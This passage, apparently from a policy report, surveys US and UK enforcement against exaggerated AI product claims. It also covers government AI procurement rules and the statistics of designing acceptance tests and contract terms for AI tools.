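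The FTC treated the claim as deceptive even though trade customers could have looked up these results themselves. A vendor therefore can't safely exaggerate just because a correct figure is available elsewhere.

In its training claim, IntelliVision also confused the number of images with the number of people. It had used pictures of about 100,000 people and made altered copies with software. Such copies can help a system cope with different lighting or angles, but they don't add any new people. The company had done some testing to support its claim about photographs and videos, but the FTC considered the testing insufficient for an unqualified promise and noted that the company had not compared demographic groups.

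The bias claim was harder to judge because people disagree about what bias means. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) listed several ways to define it, including by unequal error rates, by the developers' intentions and by their care in avoiding artificial differences. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, did not choose among them. He thought IntelliVision needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates, because it had used the word without defining it.

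The same logic could apply to words such as "reasoning", "accurate" or "hallucination-free". A legal publisher that promises "hallucination-free" citations might need evidence that the cited sources exist and that they support the sentences citing them. A vendor can avoid the need for much of this evidence by stating what it measured.

The settlement's description of acceptable testing would be a useful standard for other vendors. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, qualified people must run and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. IntelliVision must record the dates, results and methods, the number of images and of different people in them, and any changes it made to the images. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results. These records would make it hard to confuse altered copies with new faces again, or to keep only the favourable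 tests. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

### Hallucination rates advertised to hospitals

US states enforce their own laws against deceptive sales. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given it patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate.

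It takes a lot of evidence to support such a low rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no severe errors in n independent summaries is

(1 − p)^n.

To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a smaller sample would have more than a 5% chance of containing no severe errors. Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. The rate also depends on which errors the company calls severe and whether it counts them per summary or per sentence.

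The settlement included no fine, and Pieces denied breaking the law. For five years, if Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark for its products' outputs, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor confirm the claim. It must also tell customers about harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products. A hospital that learned how Pieces defined "severe" could tell whether a wrong dose or a missing allergy would count.

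### Products that did far less than advertised

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not used lawyers to check its legal features. The final order, issued in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000. According to the FTC's summary of the settlement, the company also had to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. DoNotPay now needs evidence to claim that it can replace any professional service.

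Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and other places, claiming that the scanners detected all weapons and ignored harmless items. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student, and had raised alarms over ordinary belongings. The settlement restricted Evolv's future claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts, which may have been worth more to them than a small refund.

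Air AI advertised telephone software that could "do the entire job of a full time agent" without training or management. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the software often could not place calls, book appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately. One customer spent months trying to build a demonstration for a construction company, but the software read out parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people and made up answers.

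Much of the FTC's complaint against Air AI concerns money rather than software. The FTC alleged that the company promised large earnings and full refunds, charged up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the product, and took about $19 million from customers, many of them small businesses. MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) dates the settlement to March 2026. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it and required only $50,000 because the company and its operators could not pay. The operators may no longer sell business opportunities.

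Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold small businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening". They said that it used AI to pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices, with those people's consent. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. It also alleged that the lists did not accurately match the places where customers wanted to advertise.

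Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and the other two firms $25,000 each, to compensate Cox's customers. The FTC announced in late August 2026 that the orders were final, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026). The orders will last 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

### Supplying others with sales material

MindSift and 1010 Digital Works faced a second charge, for giving Cox misleading sales pitches, marketing materials and answers to customers' questions. Under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, a company is liable for giving others the tools to deceive. The doctrine matters for AI products because a developer or supplier often writes material that another company uses to sell the product.

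The FTC explained the doctrine's limits when it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. The 2024 complaint alleged that this feature helped users deceive the public, and Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer a service that generates reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) dates the cancellation to 22 December 2025.

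According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a supplier may be liable in at least three situations: it provides deceptive sales material, it sells something inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that its customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint against Rytr showed none of these. It did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself, and it acknowledged that the tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting a genuine review. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any illegal use.

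The original complaint also called the service unfair. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC concluded that the complaint had not shown likely harm and had left out the tool's benefits. The White House had asked for a review of orders that burdened AI innovation, and the FTC decided that an order not based on a legal violation was such a burden.

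The decision does not change the law on capability claims. Rytr's case was about what customers might do with a tool, and the Commission wrote that it would continue to pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. The Commission brought the Active Listening cases five months later.

In the invented contract assistant example, a developer could be liable along with its vendors if it gave them a brochure promising 92% accuracy in contract review. It probably would not be liable if it only published an accurate system card and did not know that a vendor was misusing the card. The FTC brought no case against the Norwegian students, who had published the unfavourable results next to the good one.

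### Claims made to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has treated false AI claims as deception of investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers over such claims. Delphia had said that it used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments, but the SEC found that the firm did not have that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

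Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that the company had told investors the system removed the need for human order-takers, although people helped with the great majority of orders. Presto also failed to disclose that, for a time, the technology it used belonged to another company. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's financial condition.

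The company Nate offered a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases automatically. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, and the SEC sued him. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million while the app's automation rate was effectively zero and workers abroad entered customers' orders by hand. Unlike the FTC's settlements, the criminal charges carried a possible prison sentence.

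A product secretly run by people can fool a buyer as well as an investor. A restaurant that watched Presto's system take an order correctly would have learned that the service worked, but not whether it would still work without the hidden staff, or what it would then cost. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that AI claims remain a priority for the SEC's technology unit and that investors have also filed several lawsuits this year.

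### Where the claims went wrong

The table sorts the cases by the step at which the evidence stopped supporting the claim. IntelliVision appears twice because its claims had different faults.

| Step | Fault | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | The company had too little evidence of the advertised ability | DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision (bias and photographs) |
| Publishing | A company's own metric was probably wrong and needed a clear definition | Pieces |
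| Advertising | Public test results contradicted the claim or covered different work | Workado, IntelliVision (accuracy) |
| Advertising | The product could not do the job or worked in a different way | Air AI, Cox Media Group, Delphia, Global Predictions, Presto, Nate |
| Buying | The buyer drew too broad a conclusion from an accurate claim | None |

None of these cases concerns a developer that tested many versions of a model and published the best score. The empty last row is unsurprising, because a law office that misleads itself in its business case has not deceived a customer.

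The number of cases depends on what counts as AI-washing. The count of more than a dozen FTC cases begun in 2025 comes from Fleischaker's post for Holland & Knight, which does not list them. Between September 2024 and May 2026, the FTC brought at least nine complaints that directly dispute what an AI product could do: DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado, Air AI, the three over Active Listening, and accessiBe, which sold a tool for making websites accessible to disabled people. Only accessiBe, Workado and Air AI date from 2025. The higher count probably includes cases against money-making schemes that mentioned AI in their advertising. Those schemes can do serious harm, but the cases against them show little about how regulators treat a performance figure.

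### The proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC was taking comments on a proposed policy statement about developers that deliberately make an AI system's answers less accurate. The FTC argues that people expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, partly because of what companies say the systems can be used for. A company that distorted its system's answers for an undisclosed ideological purpose could therefore be deceiving customers.

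The proposal followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". In the proposed statement, the FTC names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says appears to pressure companies into altering their models' answers to serve the state's ideological aims. The FTC argues that federal law overrides such a law wherever the two conflict.

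One objection to this argument is that a policy statement is only an agency's interpretation of existing law. Courts don't have to accept that interpretation, so the statement may be unable to override a state law. Another is that Colorado's law is mainly about discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and reducing that discrimination doesn't necessarily require a system to produce false output.

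It is also hard to decide which changes to a model count as distortion. Developers adjust their models throughout training, for example to make them more polite or to stop them from helping with weapons. In the IntelliVision case, Ferguson described the meaning of "bias" as open to philosophical and political dispute. The same dispute could arise over whether an adjustment is ideological or corrects an error.

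The FTC's theory is easier to defend in a narrower form that covers cases such as a vendor selling a medical assistant as accurate after secretly training it to give wrong answers. The ordinary rules on deception would already apply to that vendor. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the docket entry from the FTC (2026) describes the statement as a proposal. Even in final form, the statement would do little about missing test conditions and selective reporting, which are more common problems.

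### Advertising rules in the UK

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority enforces an advertising code with a similar evidence rule. Companies must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, whether they are advertising to businesses or to the public. The Authority can tell a company to withdraw an advertisement and can publish its reasons, but it can't impose fines. It can refer companies that refuse to cooperate to Trading Standards, the public officials who enforce consumer law.

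A quick ruling that removes a false accuracy figure may help a buyer more than a large penalty three years later. A ruling also records the regulator's view of the evidence, so a buyer in another country can read it before signing a contract.

### Benchmark claims by leading developers

No regulator appears to have taken formal action against a leading AI developer over a benchmark score. The closest cases concern other kinds of claim. The US advertising industry's self-regulator, which has no legal power, examined Microsoft's productivity figures for Copilot. Italy's competition authority opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025 because it thought the company did not warn users clearly enough that its model could invent facts. The authority later accepted DeepSeek's promise to improve the warnings.

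It is much easier for regulators to challenge an invented ability than a true score that gives a false impression. In the Active Listening cases, the FTC mainly had to establish that the service did not use voice data. With a true score, it would first have to prove that reasonable customers read more into the claim than its literal meaning. Sometimes the wording makes this obvious, but the FTC acknowledged in its 1983 statement that other cases need outside evidence, such as a customer survey.

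Meta's ranking for Llama 4 illustrates the difficulty. The score Meta advertised was not for the model it released, but the announcement did say "experimental", and many of its readers were software developers. The FTC would have to show that a reasonable developer would still have taken the score to apply to the released model. Meta could answer that it had disclosed the difference, and the FTC could reply that one word was not a clear enough warning.

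Omissions are even harder to challenge. Under the FTC's statement, not every omission is deceptive, even if the information would help customers. A developer that doesn't mention the 26 variants it rejected has left out something useful, but to call this deceptive, the FTC would have to show that the published score misleads customers without it. The size of the effect matters because an excess of 2 to 4 points from choosing the best of 27 variants might not change many purchases, while a scaffold that raises a score by 37 points easily could.

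By the time investigators have obtained the test records and worked out which scaffold the tests used, the developer may have replaced the model. A company can also defend a comparison by pointing to differences between benchmarks that even specialists dispute.

The FTC can overcome these obstacles. It won a settlement from Workado even though the company's 98.3% was a true score. In that case, the students had tested the same model on general text, so the gap was already public. But the FTC does not always need a test that contradicts the claim. If it shows that customers reasonably read a claim in a certain way, the seller needs to have had evidence for that meaning. For example, if OpenAI had claimed that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals" without the phrase "well-specified knowledge work tasks", it might have needed evidence about professionals' wider work.

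A regulator that wanted a clear first case would probably look for a seller that quoted a score as its product's performance while knowing that the product used a weaker model or different settings. The seller's own records could then show the product's real score and how far it differed from the quoted one. A dispute over whether "reasoning" is a fair name for a benchmark would make a much worse first case.

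### How much the cases deter

The payments so far have been small. Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces settled without paying anything, and DoNotPay's $193,000 would be trivial for a large developer. Air AI's operators had to pay about a quarter of a cent for every dollar the FTC says they took. A company considering a false claim could reasonably treat such sums as a cost of doing business.

One reason is that the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can fine a company up to $53,088 for each violation of an existing order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not let it obtain refunds. To recover money in court, the FTC now often has to show that a company broke a more specific rule. That helps explain why the Air AI complaint relied partly on rules for telemarketing and business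 opportunities, which would not cover an ordinary software vendor's accuracy claim.

The FTC has a partial way around the limit on first fines. Its *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* states that making an objective product claim without a reasonable basis is unlawful. A company that has received the notice and knowingly makes such a claim can face fines without a previous order against it. Sending the notice to AI developers and vendors would cost little and make it harder for them to claim they didn't know the rule.

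Suspended penalties are more effective than they look. Air AI's owners had told customers in 2024 that they had spent all their money, so demanding the full $18 million would probably not have recovered it. The ban on selling business opportunities may protect future customers better. But a suspended judgment does little to help people who have already lost their savings or to deter other companies with few assets.

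The cases also come late. IntelliVision's disputed claims began in 2018, and the FTC announced its complaint in December 2024. Workado's disputed claims began in November 2022 and ended about 14 months before the order became final. Buyers choosing among models while these claims were being made would have had no warning from the regulator, and many of the competing products would have changed by the time a warning came. Orders still help later customers because they often last 20 years and cover a company's future products of the same kind.

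Another argument is that the FTC needn't intervene as much when the customers are businesses. A large company can employ experts, run its own tests and negotiate guarantees, so officials could spend their time protecting people who can't. The 1983 statement partly supports this, because under it the FTC judges a claim by the sophistication of its audience. The FTC is also supposed to look closely before acting over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, since a seller that disappoints such customers soon loses them.

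Most business AI products don't fit that description. Air AI charged from $15,000 to $100,000, and a customer normally bought once. Measuring a face recognition system's error rate takes thousands of comparisons, and even a manufacturer might not run them before choosing a supplier. Many businesses are also small. A local shop that bought Active Listening couldn't look inside the service to discover that it was an email list.

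In practice the FTC has not exempted sales to businesses. Its cases include IntelliVision, which sold to manufacturers, Cox, which sold to small businesses, and Air AI, which sold to entrepreneurs. Fleischaker concludes that the same standards apply to experienced business buyers. That seems right for explicit performance figures, because even an expert needs to trust that a quoted test result is real. A seller to experts has a stronger defence when a claim is only implied, so a large buyer may get better protection from its contract.

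## Purchasing rules, acceptance tests and contract terms

Buyers can test a product on their own work before paying for it and write the required performance into the contract. Several governments now expect their buyers to do some of this, and private companies can copy the methods and much of the wording.

### What US federal agencies must ask for

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has issued two memoranda on buying AI. The first, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), deals more directly with performance. It requires agencies to test proposed products as far as practicable when they compare bids. The contract must also let the agency evaluate the product regularly after signing, for example every quarter.

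For these later evaluations, agencies must use their own test data, which should resemble the data the product will handle in use and be inaccessible to the vendor. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but it must then supervise them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce or verify, if practicable.

M-25-22 encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before installing a new version and return to the old version if the new one falls short, but it sets no minimum accuracy. It covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, as well as later renewals. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests spellings. A word processor that people use mainly for its AI would probably be covered. The OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition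 of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, still described the memorandum as current in May 2026, and no replacement appears to have followed.

The second memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements an executive order against ideological bias in language models. It requires agencies to ask language model vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Benchmark scores for accuracy, honesty or bias are optional.

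An agency can therefore meet the minimum by collecting a card on which the developer reports the results it chooses, often without the test settings. But agencies may ask for more and use the answers to score bids if they say so in the tender. They should also make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) passed these rules on to its buyers in May. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the Office extends them.

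### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, wrote a contract clause for AI that took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing regulations that applies before formal rulemaking is complete. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

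The first draft of GSA's AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general. The final clause covers only products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It doesn't cover a gunshot detector without a language model, though M-25-22 can still apply.

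The clause is mainly about protecting data. It requires the vendor to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually, but sets no numerical target. The government may run its own automated tests for truthfulness, safety and other qualities, and may stop using the model at any time. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that these tests can cover the system as the vendor has configured it for the agency's users. This addresses the common problem of scores that come from a different version. But an agency that never runs a test will get very little evidence of performance from the clause.

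### UK, European and professional guidance

The UK has no single AI purchasing code. The government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) and *AI Playbook* (2025) advise departments to describe the problem they want to solve rather than specify a particular product, and to plan for testing and monitoring. Neither is legally binding, unlike the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. For most contracts above £5 million, the Act requires the public buyer to publish at least three performance indicators and assess the supplier against them at least once a year. The buyer chooses the indicators, so a buyer of an AI system could meet this requirement by measuring uptime and response speed without measuring wrong answers.

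The EU model contractual clauses for AI began as terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for its suppliers. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. There is a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for others. In the full version, the supplier records the system's accuracy and the method used to measure it, and the buyer may carry out audits. The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer that adopts them still has to decide what happens when accuracy is too low.

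IEEE 3119, published in 2025 by the engineers' association IEEE, is a voluntary standard for public buyers. It covers defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and its product, negotiating the contract and monitoring the result.

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Evidence of performance | Who produces it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Binding on most federal agencies | Tests before award where practicable, then regular evaluations | Agency, or vendor under supervision | No set penalty |
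| M-26-04 | Binding on federal agencies until December 2027 | A model, system or data card, with scores optional | Developer, through the vendor | Agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to put it right |
| GSA clause | In new GSA contracts for language models | None in advance, but a right to test | Agency | Agency can suspend use |
| UK Procurement Act | Law for most large public contracts | At least three indicators of the buyer's choice | Buyer, often from supplier data | Persistent poor performance can bar a supplier from later contracts |
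| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Stated accuracy and how it was measured | Supplier, with buyer audits | Depends on the rest of the contract |
| IEEE 3119 | Voluntary | Evaluation of vendor and product | Buyer, using vendor answers | Buyer decides |

None of these rules contains a pass mark, and none could, because the acceptable error rate depends on the task.

### Setting a pass mark

An acceptance test is a test on the buyer's own cases that a product must pass before the buyer accepts it. To design one, the buyer first has to work out what an error costs. The break-even rule given earlier for relying on a model's answer applies here too. If a right answer saves time s and a wrong one costs time c on average, the product is worth using when its error rate e satisfies

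e < s/(s + c).

Suppose that in the law office from the earlier example, a right answer from the contract assistant saves a lawyer 10 minutes. Lawyers notice 95% of the wrong answers and lose 10 minutes on each. They miss the other 5%, and each of those takes an average of 10 hours to fix. A wrong answer therefore wastes about 40 minutes on average (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 600), and the assistant is worth using if it is wrong less than about 20% of the time. It saves about 5 minutes per question on confidentiality agreements, where 10% of its answers are wrong, but wastes about 10 minutes per question on leases, where 40% are wrong.

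Next the office draws cases at random from last year's files, because the person who proposed the purchase might choose unusually easy ones. It should sample each kind of work separately. A sample of 300 in the office's usual mix would contain only 30 leases, and even a perfect result on 30 leases would be compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Two lawyers should mark the answers without knowing which product wrote them. They also need to check the old files, since last year's lawyer may have picked the wrong clause.

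The vendor should not see the test cases beforehand, because it could adjust the product to suit them. The cases usually pass through the vendor's computers during the test, so the office should forbid the vendor to keep them or train on them, and should use new cases next time. M-25-22 similarly requires federal contracts to ban training commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's consent.

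The office then sets the pass mark before anyone sees a result. It could accept the assistant if no more than 48 of its 300 answers to the confidentiality questions are wrong (16%). Setting the mark below 20% makes it less likely that the assistant passes by luck.

| True error rate | Chance of passing (48 errors or fewer in 300) |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 15% | 72% |
| 18% | 21% |
| 20% | 5% |

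Letting a vendor retake a failed test raises its chance of passing even if the product hasn't improved. A product with a true error rate of 20% would pass at least one of five such tests about 23% of the time. The office can allow one retest with new cases after a real change to the product, and count only the second result.

The test must use the configuration the office will buy, including the model version, prompts, document limits and number of attempts. Zava recommends testing this configuration during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model would not show how the actual service performs.

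### What 300 cases can show about rare errors

The average cost of an error can hide a few disasters, so the office should also count severe errors separately. It may well find none. Setting the formula used earlier for the hospital summaries, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% gives the highest rate p that is still reasonably compatible with n independent cases and no severe errors:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

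The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without a severe error, the buyer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The same rule gives about 300,000 summaries for Pieces Technologies' claim of a rate below 1 in 100,000.

The limit rises quickly once errors appear.

| Errors in 300 cases | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
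|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

With a 1% limit on severe errors, an office that asks 2,000 questions a month could still get 240 of them a year. A pilot of 300 cases can easily distinguish a product that is wrong 10% of the time from one that is wrong 20% of the time, but it can't establish that severe errors are very rare.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the office asked 10 questions about each of 30 contracts, one badly scanned contract could spoil 10 answers. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per contract and ρ measures how similar the results within a contract are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 300 questions provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the upper limit after a perfect result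 rises from 1% to 3.7%.

A buyer worried about rare but disastrous errors can also write deliberately difficult test cases, such as a contract with two conflicting liability clauses. These cases show what kind of mistake the checking process has to catch, but they don't give an error rate.

### Testing again after an update

A passed test applies only to the version tested. Before a vendor replaces or retires a model, GSA's clause requires the vendor to use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old model and its successor for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. Zava suggests running the same cases through both models and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task.

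Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases on which they differ matter. Suppose the new version gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 4 right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these 16 differences would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of 12 or more favoring the old version would be 3.8%. The office would have good reason to ask for the old version back.

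The vendor may be unable to provide it when another company controls the model's retirement. In that case, GSA's clause only obliges the vendor to pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its online evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November too, so a buyer that relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests in the same two months.

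Some updates change a product without changing its name. The vendor must tell the agency within seven days of identifying any material change that makes performance or truthfulness worse. The notice must describe how the vendor evaluated the change and what negative effects it found. Regular checks by the buyer are safer than relying on this notice, because it can arrive after the damage has begun and a vendor that runs few tests will identify few problems.

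### Terms that keep a claim alive

The law office can write its pass mark into the contract by requiring the assistant to make no more than 48 errors on a fresh random sample of 300 of the office's confidentiality questions, with one attempt at each and the installed configuration. This term is longer than "92% accuracy", but both sides can check it. The vendor may object that a product with a true error rate of 15%, which is still useful to the office, would fail more than a quarter of these tests. A larger sample would answer that objection without lowering the standard.

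Audit rights let the buyer check what it can't measure from outside, such as which model handled a request or how the vendor calculated a figure. Many public bodies have lacked such information. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study of records requests to 42 US agencies, which consistently had no access to basic facts about their systems, such as the training data. For AI agents, GSA's clause requires the vendor to provide a summary of the agent's steps, the models used and the sources consulted, if the system records them. The summary helps a buyer trace a wrong answer, although the clause states that it is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

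Under payment by result, the vendor earns less when the product fails, but a result can be hard to define. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents for each customer conversation its AI agent resolved, and it counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help. Some of those customers had presumably given up. M-25-22 encourages performance-based payment but asks agencies to consider carefully whether the measure matches the outcome they want. A buyer could pay only for resolved conversations where the customer did not return with the same problem within a week.

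Remedies also need to be large enough to matter. Software contracts often offer service credits, which are small discounts on a later bill. If the assistant's error rate rose from 10% to 15%, an office that asks 2,000 questions a month would get 100 more wrong answers and lose about 83 hours of lawyers' time. A 10% credit on a $1,000 subscription would be worth $100. Few vendors would agree to pay for the 83 hours, but a confident vendor risks little by letting the office leave without a penalty after two failed tests. GSA itself accepted a limit on one kind of compensation. Will reports that when the government ends an order because of the vendor's fault, the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order.

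### How a contract can cancel an advertisement

Without such terms, a buyer may have no contractual right to the advertised performance. The invented vendor promises on its website that the assistant "reviews contracts with 92% accuracy". Its standard contract might provide the service "as is", without any promise about the accuracy of its output, and include an entire-agreement clause. Under that clause, the written contract replaces everything the parties said or wrote earlier, including sales presentations and answers to questionnaires.

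Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller's factual statement about a product can become an express warranty, a binding promise, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". Courts have often applied the Code to software, but whether it covers online services is less settled. A general disclaimer usually can't cancel an express warranty under the Code. But the buyer must first show that the promise is part of the contract, and an entire-agreement clause can prevent that.

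English law is similar on promises but treats false statements separately. An entire-agreement clause alone does not stop a buyer from suing over a false statement that persuaded it to sign. A term that does exclude such claims must be reasonable, and no term can excuse the seller's own fraud. In 2010 the broadcaster BSkyB won a case against the technology company EDS over a customer service system. An EDS manager had dishonestly claimed that the company had properly analysed how long the work would take. The contract had an entire-agreement clause and a £30 million limit on liability, but neither protected EDS from the fraud claim. The case settled for £318 million.

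Most exaggerated AI claims are probably careless rather than fraudulent, so few buyers could rely on the exception for fraud. It is much cheaper to attach the vendor's claim and its test conditions to the contract and state that the attachment overrides the standard terms. GSA's clause similarly takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

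A vendor may refuse to attach its claim to the contract only because it can't predict results on unfamiliar documents. That is reasonable, but it means the buyer shouldn't rely on the claimed 92% either.

### Whether rules and pilots change anything

No published study appears to compare purchases made under these rules with similar purchases made without them. GSA's clause is less than two months old, and M-25-22 has covered new contracts for little more than a year. The evidence consists of individual cases with mixed results. A city with a mandatory AI review rejected a product, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a tool and couldn't require the vendor to test it after the award.

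Pilots have given buyers information that they would not have got from surveys alone. In late 2024 about 20,000 UK civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot in the same months with 1,000 licences and also observed people doing set tasks. Copilot users made presentations faster but to a lower standard, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than people without it. Most users were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that the time they saved had raised productivity. Only about 300 users let the department analyse their data, so its result is tentative.

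### Cost and bargaining power

Testing takes skilled time. If marking an answer takes 10 minutes, two lawyers who each mark 300 answers need 100 hours in total. An office that asks 2,000 confidentiality questions a month would save about 170 hours a month with a suitable assistant, so it would recover the testing time in less than a month. An office that asks 100 questions a month would need a year. The smaller office could use one marker and 60 cases, which would take 10 hours. But a pass mark of 6 errors, strict enough to keep out a product that is wrong 20% of the time, would also reject a product that is wrong 10% of the time in about four tests out of ten, and a looser pass mark would let in more bad products.

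A buyer can reduce the cost of testing by ending the test as soon as the product has failed. With a limit of 48 errors, a product that is wrong 40% of the time would usually make its 49th error after about 120 cases.

Small buyers also have little power to change a vendor's contract. Even GSA softened its clause after industry objected, and several duties now require only "reasonable" or "best" efforts. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier critics were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power.

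A small buyer that can't negotiate can still choose a monthly subscription over a three-year contract, because being able to leave gives it much of the protection of a formal remedy. Small buyers can also share the cost of testing, as the local governments behind the AI FactSheet share vendors' answers. A joint test should report results for each kind of case separately, so that every member can weight them by its own mix of cases. The organisers would also have to replace the cases regularly, since a test that hundreds of buyers use is more likely to leak.

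### Pilots that do not resemble full use

A pilot often makes a product look better than it will in regular use. Its users tend to be volunteers who like new technology, the vendor may send its best staff to help, and reviewers check more carefully than they will a year later. A pilot can also understate a product's value, because people are still learning to use it and the buyer may not have connected it to all its files. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, volunteers received most of the licences and randomly chosen staff received about 30%. A buyer that uses this design can compare the two groups to see how much the volunteers' enthusiasm affects the results.

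A buyer can also run the product on live work without letting anyone use its answers, then compare those answers with what the staff did. This tests the product on real cases at no risk to clients, but it doesn't show how people will behave once they start to rely on the answers.

To estimate the rate of severe errors more precisely, the buyer has to keep measuring after the purchase. If the law office checks 25 randomly chosen answers a week, it will have checked 1,300 after a year. If none contains a severe error and the product hasn't changed, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate falls to about 0.23%. The sample also covers ordinary users, current documents and tired reviewers, which a pilot of 300 old files cannot.

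## Which disclosure standards would keep deployers' beliefs accurate

When buyers run their own acceptance tests, each repeats much of the work that others have done. If vendors published the right facts about each claim, buyers could test less and choose their test cases better. Some economic theory suggests that competition will push sellers to publish such facts even if no rule requires it.

### Why silence should count against a seller

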